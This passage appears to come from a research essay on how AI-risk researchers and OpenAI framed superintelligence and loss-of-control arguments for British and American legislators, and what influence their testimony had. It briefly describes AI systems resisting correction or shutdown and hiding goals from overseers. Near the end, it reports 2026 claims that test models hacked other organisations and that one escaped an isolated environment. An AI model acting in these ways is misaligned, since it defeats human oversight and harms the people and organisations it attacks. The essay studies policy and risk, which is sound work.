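Cohen also proposed a law that was more specific than anything Musk had offered the governors. He thought "AI" was the wrong thing to regulate, because nobody could agree on what it meant. He wanted governments to ban only systems that learn how the world works and use that knowledge to plan far ahead, and to leave alone those that predict things or imitate people. He argued that an AI that imitated a human would be no more likely to take over the world than the human was. The boundary between these two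 kinds of system has become harder to draw, because companies now train language models, which began by imitating human writing, to carry out long tasks.

Bell objected that the whole world would have to agree to such a ban, and that somebody might break it anyway. Cohen asked him to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that actually killed everyone. He argued that no country would race to press it if they all understood what it did. This shows why an agreement would hold once everybody shared Cohen's view of the danger, but most of the MPs in the room did not yet share it.

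Neither witness would give a date. Cohen thought there was a small chance of such a system within five years and a chance that it would take another 60. Osborne said machines might well surpass people this century, though he didn't think it was imminent.

The committee then heard from a health technology company and the trade association techUK. Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative, began her questions to techUK by saying that "despite some of the apocalyptic things", Britain should embrace the opportunity. techUK's representative said the supermarket Ocado had used an algorithm during the pandemic to serve 6,000 more customers a week by leaving bottled water off its vans.

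## How researchers changed the superintelligence argument for official audiences

Michael Cohen was unusually direct when he told MPs in January 2023 that superhuman AI "could kill everyone". Bostrom and Ord had each published a book about how humanity might end, but they left out much of the argument when they advised officials. Comparing what the same people, or the same company, wrote for the public with what they told legislators shows most clearly what changed.

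### Three pairs of texts

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and appeared before the Lords AI committee in October 2017. Ord published *The Precipice* in 2020 and sent a submission to another Lords committee in January 2021. OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, and Brockman and Clark testified to House committees over the next 14 months. The publications and the testimony are not perfectly comparable, since a book has hundreds of pages and Bostrom shared his session with two other witnesses.

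| Text | Outcome named | Mechanism | Probability of catastrophe | Timescale | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Human extinction, or the permanent loss of a good future | A capable system pursues a badly chosen goal and resists correction | None given | Surveys suggest even odds of human-level AI by about mid-century | Solve the control problem first, and build superintelligence only for everyone's benefit |
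| Bostrom to the Lords | Surveillance, autonomous weapons, some lost jobs | People put AI to harmful uses | None given | Ten years | Learn from Canada, open up government data, lead "in the moral space" |
| Ord, *The Precipice* | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential | A system with the wrong goals gains power and resists being switched off | 1 in 10 | 100 years | Research on alignment, and ways to govern advanced AI |
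| Ord to the Lords | A catastrophe from which Britain could not recover | An AI told to maximise a bank balance commits crimes | 1 in 10 | 100 years | Three officials, experts to track progress, computing power for researchers |
| OpenAI's Charter | Harm to humanity, or too much power in too few hands | A race leaves too little time for safety | None given | Uncertain | Developers should cooperate near the end |
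| OpenAI to the House | Misuse, bias, unsafe design, change too fast to manage | A system pursues a badly specified goal | None given | AGI perhaps sooner than most people expect | Government measurement of AI |

Bostrom changed the argument the most. He gave the peers one idea from his book *Superintelligence*, that the benefits of machine intelligence should go to all of humanity, not to one company or nation. In the book, this idea follows a long discussion of how rival developers might skimp on safety to win. The peers heard the conclusion without that discussion, so it could easily have sounded like a statement about corporate responsibility.

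He also gave them a different reason to care about safety. According to the House of Lords transcript, he said that doing AI "responsibly, safely and ethically" would help Britain make technical progress, because talented researchers want to work for responsible employers. In his book, by contrast, he treats safety as a reason to be careful about how fast the technology advances, and he told another Lords committee much the same in 2014.

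Ord kept his number and dropped the reasoning behind it. In *The Precipice* he explains that experts as a group see roughly a one in two chance that AI will outperform people at almost every task within a century. He adds that nobody should be shocked if such systems then took control of our future. His estimate for unaligned AI therefore implies something like this:

chance of catastrophe = chance of such AI × chance that it goes disastrously wrong

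1 in 10 = 1 in 2 × 1 in 5

The first figure comes from expert opinion and the second is Ord's judgment. He also tells readers that the case for AI risk is more speculative than the case for any other major risk in the book. If the peers had seen both steps, they could have argued about each one. A peer who thought there was only a one in four chance of such AI this century would have put the overall risk at one in 20, which is still alarming.

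Ord also described the harm in more local terms. In his book an existential catastrophe destroys humanity's potential, but in his submission it destroys "the UK's present and the future". He told the Lords that managing such risks better could be expected to save millions of lives and billions of pounds. The Treasury uses these units, but the amounts are tiny compared with the stakes in his book, which include everyone who might ever live.

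OpenAI changed its message least. Brockman took his definition of AGI straight from the Charter, and Clark attached the whole document to his testimony in April 2018. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival and suggested that this might apply if the rival had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. It also expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. Both points raised questions for Congress, such as who would judge the odds and how outsiders would check a company that published less. OpenAI's witnesses asked Congress for measurement but did not propose any law to back up the promise.

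### What the changes had in common

Researchers who worried about losing control of AI often talked to officials about transparency. Cotton-Barratt did so with MPs, and Bostrom told the Lords about attempts to extract simple rules from large neural networks. The subject suited both researchers and officials, because a patient and a safety researcher both want to know why a system made a decision. But the patient needs an explanation after the decision, from a system that has no reason to hide anything. The safety researcher needs to discover a bad goal before a system acts on it, when the system may be trying to hide that goal. Discovering a bad goal also doesn't show anyone how to replace it with a good one.

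Researchers often gave officials surveys instead of the argument. Surveys are easy for a committee to use, since an MP can understand "a 50% chance by 2050" without following a philosophical thesis about goals. But a survey of dates only estimates when a machine might arrive, and gives no reason to think it would be dangerous. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat, because few of them expected it soon. Allan Dafoe, who later led research on AI governance at FHI, and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument does not require superintelligence to be close. The Lords reasoned similarly to Etzioni when they called such threats "remote", a conclusion that witnesses had made easy to reach by offering officials mostly dates.

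National leadership was the most common reason researchers gave for acting. Whittlestone's think tank, CLTR, told MPs that Britain was well placed to become "a world leader" in managing extreme risks from AI. Ord told the peers that his plan would give the government the world's most robust system for managing extreme risks. Bostrom said Britain was already strong in ethics research, and added that perhaps he should declare a conflict of interest.

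Leading the world in AI safety is hard to separate from racing to build AI, although the two goals are different and other countries can also use British safety research. Ord said that the computing power he wanted for safety researchers was also critical for "UK scientific and economic leadership", and he suggested buying it from British data centres to strengthen the country's AI industry. A minister could use the same reasoning to spend all the money on the industry.

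The researchers also asked for very little. Ord's proposed AI unit would have cost £260,000 a year to manage what he considered the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. He called the whole plan an "MVP", a start-up term for the smallest version of a product worth trying, so he presumably hoped it would grow. Starting small made sense because the government had few people who understood the subject and could not have spent a large budget well. But officials also judge how worried a witness is by what he asks for, and a minister may doubt that someone who requests three civil servants fully believes his own estimate of a one in ten chance of catastrophe.

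### The case for joining near-term and long-term concerns

Some researchers saw good intellectual reasons to discuss present and future problems together. In 2019 Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that splitting the debate into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake, and that the connections between the two deserved more attention.

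Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the words themselves caused some of the trouble. Carina Prunkl worked at FHI and Jess Whittlestone at the Leverhulme Centre. They found that researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" for four different choices:

- **Capabilities:** whether to study the AI that exists or much more advanced AI.
- **Impacts:** whether to study effects on society now or far into the future.
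- **Certainty:** whether to work on problems people understand fairly well or on more speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** whether to consider harms of every size or concentrate on the largest.

Each of these is a scale, and a problem can fall at different points on different scales. The algorithms of 2020 might worsen inequality for generations, which would be a long-term impact of existing technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such questions because they belonged to neither camp, and said most of their own work was in this area. Even careful writers mixed up the scales. Miles Brundage, for instance, defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term ones by how advanced the AI is.

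These distinctions would have helped Bostrom answer the Lords, who first asked about the coming decade. He described the capabilities and impacts he expected by 2027. He could have added that the danger he worried about most was uncertain and probably further away, but extreme enough to justify starting research within the decade. That would have answered their question and explained why he ran his institute.

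Prunkl and Whittlestone also advised researchers to be explicit about the assumptions behind their priorities. They praised Dafoe for saying at the start of FHI's research agenda on AI governance that it focused on extreme risks, though they wished he had explained why. Their advice was about how researchers should talk to each other, but if it also applies to how researchers talk to officials, most of the oral evidence fell short of it.

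Whittlestone followed it fairly closely herself. Her submission to the Lords, written with Avin and colleagues at CSER, begins by defining extreme risks and explaining how the centre classifies them. Her later submission to MPs names extreme risks from AI directly.

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made a more practical case in the journal *AI and Ethics*. Stix had coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Maas was another author of the CSER submission. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do but not on why, as judges do when they reach the same verdict for different reasons. Stix and Maas thought the two camps could likewise cooperate on particular AI policies and keep their own views.

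For example, Joy Buolamwini and Brockman could both support government testing of AI for different reasons. But such agreement lasts only as long as both sides want the same policy, and an official who heard only the shared request would not know that one of the parties feared extinction.

### Strategy, uncertainty or the committees' questions?

Some evidence suggests that researchers toned down the argument deliberately. In a 2018 paper, Seth Baum, who runs an American think tank on global catastrophes, urged the two camps, which he called "presentists" and "futurists", to cooperate. He advised that emphasising near-term AI would often be advantageous because policymakers were more interested in it. But nothing shows that Bostrom, Ord or OpenAI's witnesses were following this advice.

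The emails between OpenAI's founders are better evidence about OpenAI, because they show Altman and Brockman thinking about how officials would see the company. That isn't necessarily dishonest, since Wooldridge came to the Lords with a list of points he wanted to make, and most witnesses probably do the same.

Real uncertainty explains other parts of the record. Brockman wouldn't give Congress a date for AGI, and in 2018 nobody had good grounds for one. Cotton-Barratt told MPs that aligning AI might be easy or hard, which fairly summarized the disagreement among researchers. But a researcher who is uncertain whether something will happen should still say that it might. Ord was very uncertain and still included an estimate of one in ten in his submission.

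Bostrom's record is also hard to explain by uncertainty. Probably nine months after his Lords session, he gave a parliamentary group his "virtually certain" warning about uncontrolled AI. There is no sign that he had become more confident in between, but the question was different. According to the APPG for Future Generations, that meeting was about how to make AI safe for humans. The Lords committee asked about opportunities and risks over a decade, had shown the witnesses its questions beforehand, and had to finish at 4.45.

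OpenAI's testimony shows the same pattern. Brockman said almost nothing about misalignment at a 2016 Senate hearing on competitiveness, but a good deal about it at a 2018 House hearing that was partly about AGI. The hearings' topics may not fully explain the difference, because OpenAI had published its Charter in between and may have become more willing to discuss misalignment in public.

Written evidence also supports this explanation. People who wrote to a committee could choose what to emphasise, and they were usually franker. Price put "the Long View" in the title of his submission to MPs, and FHI's evidence to the Lords covered the long-term risks that Bostrom left out in person, as The Entrepreneurs Network noted. Parliament publishes such documents, so people who wanted to hide their concerns would be unlikely to include them. Bostrom's argument was also public. *Superintelligence*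 had sold more than 250,000 copies, according to a case study submitted to REF 2021, a national assessment of university research.

Still, witnesses can go beyond what they are asked, as Cohen did when he answered a question about everyday risks with his warning. Bostrom had a sympathetic opening too, because Viscount Ridley had debated him in Mexico the year before and knew his views. Clement-Jones also told the witnesses they could send more evidence afterwards if they wanted to expand on anything.

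The committees' questions therefore best explain what witnesses left out in person, though they only made those omissions easy and didn't require them. They don't explain what the witnesses asked for. Ord wrote his own list of proposals, and Brockman and Clark chose to ask for measurement, so the small budgets and the appeals to national leadership look more like judgments about what officials would accept.

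### Whose values?

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, objected to some of the premises behind the advice. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER, so they were criticising their own field. They argued that its most influential thinkers, including Bostrom and Ord, relied on a "techno-utopian approach" that combined three beliefs:

- Transhumanism: it would be good for people to become, or be succeeded by, beings with longer and better lives.
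- Total utilitarianism: the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing in total, so creating more happy people makes the world better.
- Strong longtermism: for some decisions, the effects on the very distant future matter most.

These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom classifies a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the most advanced technology physically possible, as one kind of existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that this would include a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology. Most people would not put that in the same category as nuclear extinction.

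They had some evidence that such views are unusual. Fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of those who replied were men. The field's money also came from a small group. According to Cremer and Kemp, Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021, though not all of it concerned existential risk.

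Cremer and Kemp accepted that an unpopular view can be correct, but they worried that definitions and estimates could hide moral assumptions from the people who rely on them. For example, Ord's one-in-ten estimate is for existential catastrophe, which in his book includes a future where people survive but permanently lose control of it. A peer could easily have taken the figure as the chance that everyone dies, and the submission did not give separate figures for extinction and loss of control.

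Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study how humanity might go extinct separately from the ethics of why that would be bad, to bring in people with other values and methods, and to let the public deliberate on the policies. The revised version of their paper, *Democratising Risk* (2024), added a warning about "response risk", the danger that a remedy for a catastrophe does more harm than good. For example, a government that believed extinction was near might accept surveillance it would otherwise reject.

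One answer is that officials don't need any of the three beliefs, because someone who has never thought about posthuman beings still has a reason to avoid being killed by a machine. Ord's book offers other moral grounds for protecting humanity, such as duties between generations. Cremer and Kemp agreed that these are reasons to care about extinction, but did not agree that they lead to strong longtermism.

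In 2023 the researchers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley turned this answer into advice. They argued that strong longtermism asks the present generation for sacrifices that democratic governments cannot demand, and that longtermists should instead ask governments to apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes. The method is simple:

expected lives saved = population × reduction in the chance that everyone dies

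If Ord's plan, at £8.26 million a year, lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed all 67 million people in Britain by one in a million, it would save 67 lives on average, at about £123,000 each. British transport officials were then willing to spend around £2 million to prevent one road death. On that assumption, the plan looks like good value even without counting future generations, but nobody could show that it would reduce the risk by even that much.

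The Lords also heard more than one approach to extreme risks. CSER's submission on the subject used a method that Shahar Avin and others had developed. Cremer and Kemp named this method as one of the few alternatives to Bostrom's framework, so their criticism applies better to Ord's table of probabilities than to everything the Lords heard from the network.

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at Antwerp, made a harsher accusation in *Effective Altruism* (2023). She argued that concern about AI safety was a way to make transhumanism respectable. She cited a 2002 strategy paper in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised fellow transhumanists to stress safety and fairness to win political support. She also quoted Bostrom's 2015 remark that it would be "a huge tragedy" if people never developed machine intelligence. The Lords would have benefited from hearing that remark, since it shows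 he wanted people to build superintelligence eventually, once they could do so safely.

Hughes's paper shows that one prominent transhumanist recommended the tactic, but not that researchers who later warned about AI were insincere. The testimony also fits her theory badly. If talk of extinction was a tool for winning over policymakers, one would expect witnesses to use it often, but Bostrom and OpenAI's witnesses mostly left it out of their testimony and used it with other audiences.

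### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Gleiberman also repeated a common complaint that speculation about future AI uses up attention and money that should go to bias, misinformation and lost jobs. She did not measure whether this happens. An experiment could test whether concern about one problem reduces concern about the other, but the complaint also depends on the claim that present harms deserve the attention more, which an experiment cannot test.

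Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested how headlines about AI affect people's concerns in three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. The study was published in 2025 in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophes but not less worried about immediate harms. Across the experiments, people were more concerned about immediate harms than existential risk.

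This is good evidence that the public can worry about both, but weaker evidence about legislatures. A survey participant can worry more about everything without giving anything up, while committee sessions and ministers' staff are fixed in number.

In hearings before 2023, present concerns usually left little room for long-term ones. The Lords AI committee, for example, left loss of control out of its chapter on risks. Modest requests also reduced the competition between the two, because the same money could address both. Ord wanted a team to track AI's progress and study its economic effects and its use by criminals, as well as the chance of a global catastrophe.

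The conflict is more likely when a witness openly ranks the problems. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later did so before Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, telling its members that they had the hard job of separating "mundane issues" such as privacy, algorithmic bias and unemployment from the "bigger issues" of advanced AI and existential risk. In 2018 the Lords had used the word "mundane" for the risks they thought were real. A committee that accepted Yampolskiy's ranking would have a reason to spend less time on bias, which is what the critics fear.

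## Whether the testimony influenced policy

Critics who fear that talk of extinction crowds out present harms assume that officials were listening to it. Whether they were depends on what counts as influence, and four outcomes are easy to confuse:

- An invitation. Bostrom spoke to two Lords committees, so somebody thought he was worth hearing.
- A quotation. MPs used Cotton-Barratt's evidence in six places in their 2016 report, but mostly on subjects other than the one he had come to discuss.
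- An adopted recommendation. The same MPs asked for a standing commission on AI, much as several submissions had, and the government never created it.
- A change in what a government does. The best candidate before ChatGPT is Britain's National AI Strategy of 2021, which told officials to coordinate work on assessing the risk of "non-aligned" AGI.

### Why credit is hard to assign

Anyone can check the first three outcomes against published documents. A change in government policy is harder to trace to testimony, because it usually has several causes and ministers seldom say where they got an idea.

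In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, the political scientist Daniel Schiff (2023) uses the multiple streams framework to explain how subjects reach the policy agenda. In this framework, three partly independent things must coincide. Officials must see a problem, specialists must have a solution that looks feasible and acceptable, and the political mood must favour action. People who have promoted a solution for years then try to attach it to whatever problem officials are currently concerned about.

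On this account, dividing the credit may make no sense. Suppose several researchers ask for government testing of AI and nothing happens. Five years later, a new product alarms ministers, who set up a testing institute. They might not have acted without the product, and they might have chosen a different response if the researchers hadn't asked for testing.

Much advice also leaves no public record. Sandberg mentions that several junior researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) went on secondment to the government to advise on technology policy. Drafting a minister's briefing may well influence policy more than testifying for an hour.

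Zelizer (2018) pointed out in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* that theories of committees and lobbying assume information changes legislators' minds, but that there was little direct evidence for this. He tested the assumption by giving policy research on pending proposals to randomly chosen state legislators.

### An experiment on state legislators

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff of Purdue University ran a similar experiment about AI. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email all of the about 7,300 state legislators in the United States, randomly assigning each legislator one of six messages (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

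Each email combined one of three kinds of content with a framing that stressed either technological competition or ethics. Some legislators received a story about AI, some received expert information with a fact sheet, and a comparison group received only background on the think tank. All the emails invited the recipient to a webinar on AI for state legislators that December. The researchers measured engagement by whether people clicked the links, registered for the webinar or attended it.

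According to the abstract of their paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%, compared with the background message. These are relative increases:

relative increase = (engagement with the story or information − engagement with background only) ÷ engagement with background only

If 10% of the comparison group had engaged, for example, the figures would be 12.8% for expert information and 13.4% for stories. The difference is small, and the researchers concluded that stories were just as effective as expert information.

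Legislators were as interested in ethics as in economic competition, regardless of party. Engagement was higher in states with less experience of AI policy and in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Legislatures with fewer staff and shorter sessions, which probably most needed help, were therefore harder to reach.

The researchers registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to report only favorable results. But they measured attention, and a legislator can click on a link without changing a vote. Their stories were also about real events and rivalries, such as competition with China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. A story about human extinction might have drawn more attention, or led readers to dismiss the sender as a crank.

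The experiment gives witnesses who relied on dates from surveys a reason to tell stories as well. Brockman told Congress about the simulated boat race only in a written answer after the hearing, while Michael Cohen told MPs his stories about a dog and a bear in person.

### What researchers have counted

A count of how often legislators mentioned AGI or extinction before and after the main hearings would be useful evidence. The available counts cover AI in general and do not separate remarks about superintelligence from remarks about, for example, hospital software. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), mentions of AI and machine learning were still rising in the US Congress and the UK Parliament in 2020, but fell in Canada's parliament.

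Schiff analysed 63 US government AI strategy documents published between 2016 and 2020. Officials mentioned ethics surprisingly often, but most of the events and statistics they cited were about the economy or foreign competition. Most of the solutions they proposed were also familiar, such as more research, better access to data and more skilled workers. Ethical concerns seemed to do better when somebody could offer a technical fix, as with privacy.

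Officials liked the idea of measuring AI, perhaps partly because it looked feasible. Researchers had no comparable fix to offer for the control problem itself.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. She grouped statements by theme instead of counting them. She classed ten of 16 participants as industry representatives, though elsewhere she gave the number of witnesses as 21. She found that senators often adopted three industry ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are serving the national interest.

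Her examples show how a message can change when a legislator repeats it. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At a later hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also accepted much of the experts' warning, and thought superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away", but he did not take up their call for a pause in development. "I don't think it's going to happen," he said.

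Leach was looking for the industry's influence, not the safety researchers', because she thinks AI models copy and predict rather than learn and regards much talk of AGI as hype. Another researcher could study the hearings using the approach of *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), which examined the Swedish debate after ChatGPT. *Setting the AI Agenda* coded each article by whether it emphasised short-term risk, long-term risk or neither, and found that academics were leading the debate, not politicians.

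### What the researchers claimed

The researchers and their institutions made bolder claims about their own influence, and they had reasons to. Britain uses the Research Excellence Framework (REF) to help decide how much public research money each university receives. Impact outside universities counted for a quarter of the score in 2021, and universities submitted case studies as evidence of it. Cambridge submitted one on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Sam Hilton, who ran the parliamentary group for future generations, described the group's achievements in a chapter of *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021). Sandberg's history of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) includes some similar claims.

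| Claim | Source | Support offered | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSER persuaded OpenAI to be more careful about publishing | Cambridge | A statement from the Partnership on AI | OpenAI staff helped write the report that recommended this |
| CSER had a "significant influence" on the EU's White Paper on AI | Cambridge | Copies of the advice it sent | They show what CSER wrote, not what officials used |
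| Lord Bird's campaign for a Future Generations Bill would not exist without CSER | Cambridge | A statement from Lord Bird | The bill was about short-term thinking in general, not AI |
| The parliamentary group got the Lords to set up their committee on extreme risks | Hilton | The group asked for it, and the Lords agreed | The pandemic gave peers their own reason |
| The UN invited Bostrom to address its General Assembly | Sandberg | A photograph of him at the UN | He spoke at a side event |

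The University of Cambridge's case study, *Existential Risk*, does not claim that CSER changed any official's mind about superintelligence. Its closest evidence is that the Lords AI committee cited a report CSER helped write on malicious uses of AI. The university had good reason to present its best evidence, so it probably had nothing stronger on superintelligence. Some of the people who vouched for CSER had ties to it. Lord Browne, who praised its work on biosecurity, was a visiting researcher there, and the Future of Life Institute, whose president supplied another statement, shares a co-founder with CSER.

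CSER claimed more credit for itself in an activity report from early 2020. Under a heading that included the word "Impact", it listed meetings, conference talks and a researcher's attendance at a reception in Whitehall. It also said it had founded the parliamentary group. Hilton says two Cambridge students, Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones, founded the group with CSER's support. Both accounts may be partly right, since Jones was also affiliated with CSER.

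Hilton had a personal stake in this account. Grants paid his salary, he was a CSER affiliate, and the book came from Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors. His chapter, "A Little Bit of Funding Goes a Long Way", reports that between March 2019 and April 2020 the group cost £38,000, held eleven events and grew from 23 parliamentarians to 75. It also reports that the phrase "future generations" became about two and a half times as common in parliamentary debates after the group began. But MPs often use that phrase about climate change, which was getting much more attention in those years anyway.

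His claim about the Lords committee is the most persuasive because it concerns a specific request and decision. He calls the committee the group's "one significant success". Lord Rees, an officer of the group, later sat on it. The Lords choose such inquiries from proposals by members, so their records might show how much the group's request mattered. Still, the group won only a year of hearings. Hilton estimated that governments implement about 40% of select committee recommendations and expected ministers to be fairly receptive, but they agreed only with the "spirit" of the report.

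Sandberg acknowledges that FHI was often not the only early group working on a subject. He also says that the Paymaster General, a government minister, spoke favourably of *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on extreme risks that FHI helped to write. This praise doesn't show that the government did anything differently.

### Who and what came back after 2022

Within eight months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, several familiar people and organisations were advising much more powerful audiences. On 16 May 2023 Altman testified to Blumenthal's Senate subcommittee. About eleven senators took an interest, including Lindsey Graham, the full committee's senior Republican, according to Akin Gump's *Congressional AI Hearing Summaries* (2023). Altman asked for a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable models. Musk had asked the governors for something similar in 2017,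 while Brockman had told the House in 2018 that no new agency was necessary.

Russell testified to the same subcommittee in July, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Russell estimated that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, which he called "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Huw Price had made much the same point to MPs in 2016.

The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, with Britain in the chair. Two outside experts briefed it. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences spoke about the risk of human extinction, a subject Bostrom had raised with diplomats in New York in 2015 at a side event. Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, said that governments needed ways to test AI systems, much as he had told the US House in 2018.

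In December the Senate held a private forum on "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had written to the White House in 2016, sent a statement. Omaar (2023), a sceptic, also sent one, *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, which called claims that developers were "playing God" misleading. The word "alignment" was now in the title of a Senate event, but many in Congress still understood catastrophe mainly as misuse. The published record of a Senate Homeland Security Committee hearing in the same Congress gives the example of AI helping terrorists to develop unconventional weapons.

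Government measurement has lasted best of the earlier proposals. Britain announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test the most capable models, and the United States put its own institute inside NIST, the agency Clark had recommended for such work. Many others had also wanted NIST to do this, so its selection does not prove that Clark's testimony had an effect. The connection through staff is clearer. Jade Leung, an early member of FHI's AI governance team and a co-author of *Future Proof*, became the British institute's chief technology officer. This suggests training people who later joined the government may have mattered more than giving evidence to it.

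Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and ministers now often mention it when parliamentarians ask about superintelligence. In January 2026 the government told the Lords that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether it was achievable, and said the institute was helping to assess emerging risks (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). A month later Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, did not promise to add them, but replied that all risks were under review and that the 2025 register already treated AI as a "chronic risk" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

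Parliamentarians now hear and use the argument that Bostrom left out of his evidence in 2017. The House of Lords Library has told peers in a briefing that experts have identified theoretical ways in which people could lose control of AI, though it is uncertain how likely this is. *A pause on superintelligent AI*, lovkush's account of a Lords debate, covers both an intelligence explosion and an AI that seeks power. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law.

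### Did ChatGPT and the companies do it instead?

A simpler explanation for the change is that politicians tried ChatGPT, their constituents became worried, and AI companies' own leaders said the danger was real. Researchers had been giving evidence for eight years, but the Senate hearings, the Security Council meeting and the safety institutes all came within about a year of ChatGPT's release.

Blumenthal's account partly supports this. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI* reproduces his remarks from the July 2023 hearing, where he said that the word he kept hearing from the public was "scary". He then told the three witnesses that "the nightmares are reinforced in a way by the testimony" they had submitted. In his telling, the public was already frightened, and the experts gave him reasons to take the fear seriously.

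*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) found statistical evidence that public attention to AI tends to come before federal policymakers' attention. But Schiff's dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), found that the public did not seem to direct officials towards AI's social and ethical effects. Public interest may therefore put AI on the agenda without determining which dangers officials discuss.

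Politicians often cite what AI companies have said. According to the Brennan Center, everyone at a private Senate meeting in September 2023, mostly technology chief executives, raised a hand when asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. Fortune (2026) reported that when politicians in London recognised AI as a security threat in July 2026, one supporter, Berger, complained that companies were racing towards superintelligence "despite acknowledging that it could pose an existential threat".

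Accidents may now persuade legislators more than testimony from professors or executives does. In a letter of 10 August 2026, published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), members of Congress asked for immediate hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. They cited announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic that test models had hacked other organisations. One of OpenAI's models had reportedly escaped an environment meant to have no internet access. Members of Congress had also become more willing to discuss such fears unprompted. At a House subcommittee's roundtable that April, a general discussion of AI turned to "the existential", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026).

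ChatGPT's release cannot fully explain governments' interest in advanced AI risk, since the British government wrote about non-aligned AGI more than a year earlier. The companies' warnings were also not independent of the researchers. Musk had recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* before he helped found OpenAI, and people who shared the researchers' concerns founded Anthropic. If Altman's warning influenced a senator, Bostrom may deserve some credit for writing the book, but not for testifying to the Lords.

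Internal government papers would be the best evidence for separating these causes. Drafts of the 2021 strategy might show who suggested the sentence about AGI, and whether that person cited testimony, a book or a conversation. The government normally transfers such records to the National Archives after 20 years, but researchers could request some sooner.

Parliamentary debates are already public. A researcher could count how often peers on the 2017 AI committee raised loss of control before and after its hearings, and compare them with other peers:

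effect of the hearings = change among committee members − change among other peers

If, before ChatGPT's release, the committee's members changed no more than their colleagues, and everyone changed afterwards, the hearings probably had little effect. The comparison would be imperfect because peers who join an AI committee are already interested in the subject and may follow news about it more closely.

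Comparing countries gives rougher evidence. Japan and Singapore also set up AI safety institutes, although these witnesses had testified mostly in London, Washington and Brussels and at the UN. That counts against the idea that a country needed the testimony to act, but both could have been following Britain and America.

The Schiffs' method could test the companies' role directly. Researchers could send legislators the same warning about losing control of AI, attributed at random to a professor, the head of an AI company or nobody, and add a news report of a real incident to half the messages. They would learn more by tracking not only legislators' clicks but also the questions legislators asked and the bills they sponsored over the following year.

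## How the witnesses' forecasts compare with what happened

Enough time has passed to check some of the witnesses' forecasts about when general AI might arrive and what AI would soon be able to do. Most of the quotations below are from transcripts of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, the House of Lords and the U.S. House of Representatives. The White House entry is from the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and Clark's is from his written statement.

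| Speaker and date | Statement | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jennings, May 2016 | General AI is "an extremely long way away" and will trouble nobody present "during their lifetime" | Too confident: systems that do many kinds of mental work were in wide use within seven years |
| Cotton-Barratt, May 2016 | Experts give even odds of human-level AI by 2040–2050, and perhaps 10% "within the 2020s" | Undecided, but the even-odds dates now look late |
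| White House, October 2016 | Human-level AI is "very unlikely" in the next 20 years | Runs until 2036, but looks much too confident |
| Bostrom, October 2017 | Progress on reasoning and language over ten years is "an open question" | Answered within nine years: there was a great deal |
| Wooldridge, October 2017 | General AI, meaning conscious machines, is "not in sight" | Machines now converse fluently, but nobody has an agreed test for consciousness |
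| Wooldridge, October 2017 | Driverless vehicles on motorways within five years are "entirely plausible" | Did not happen by 2022 |
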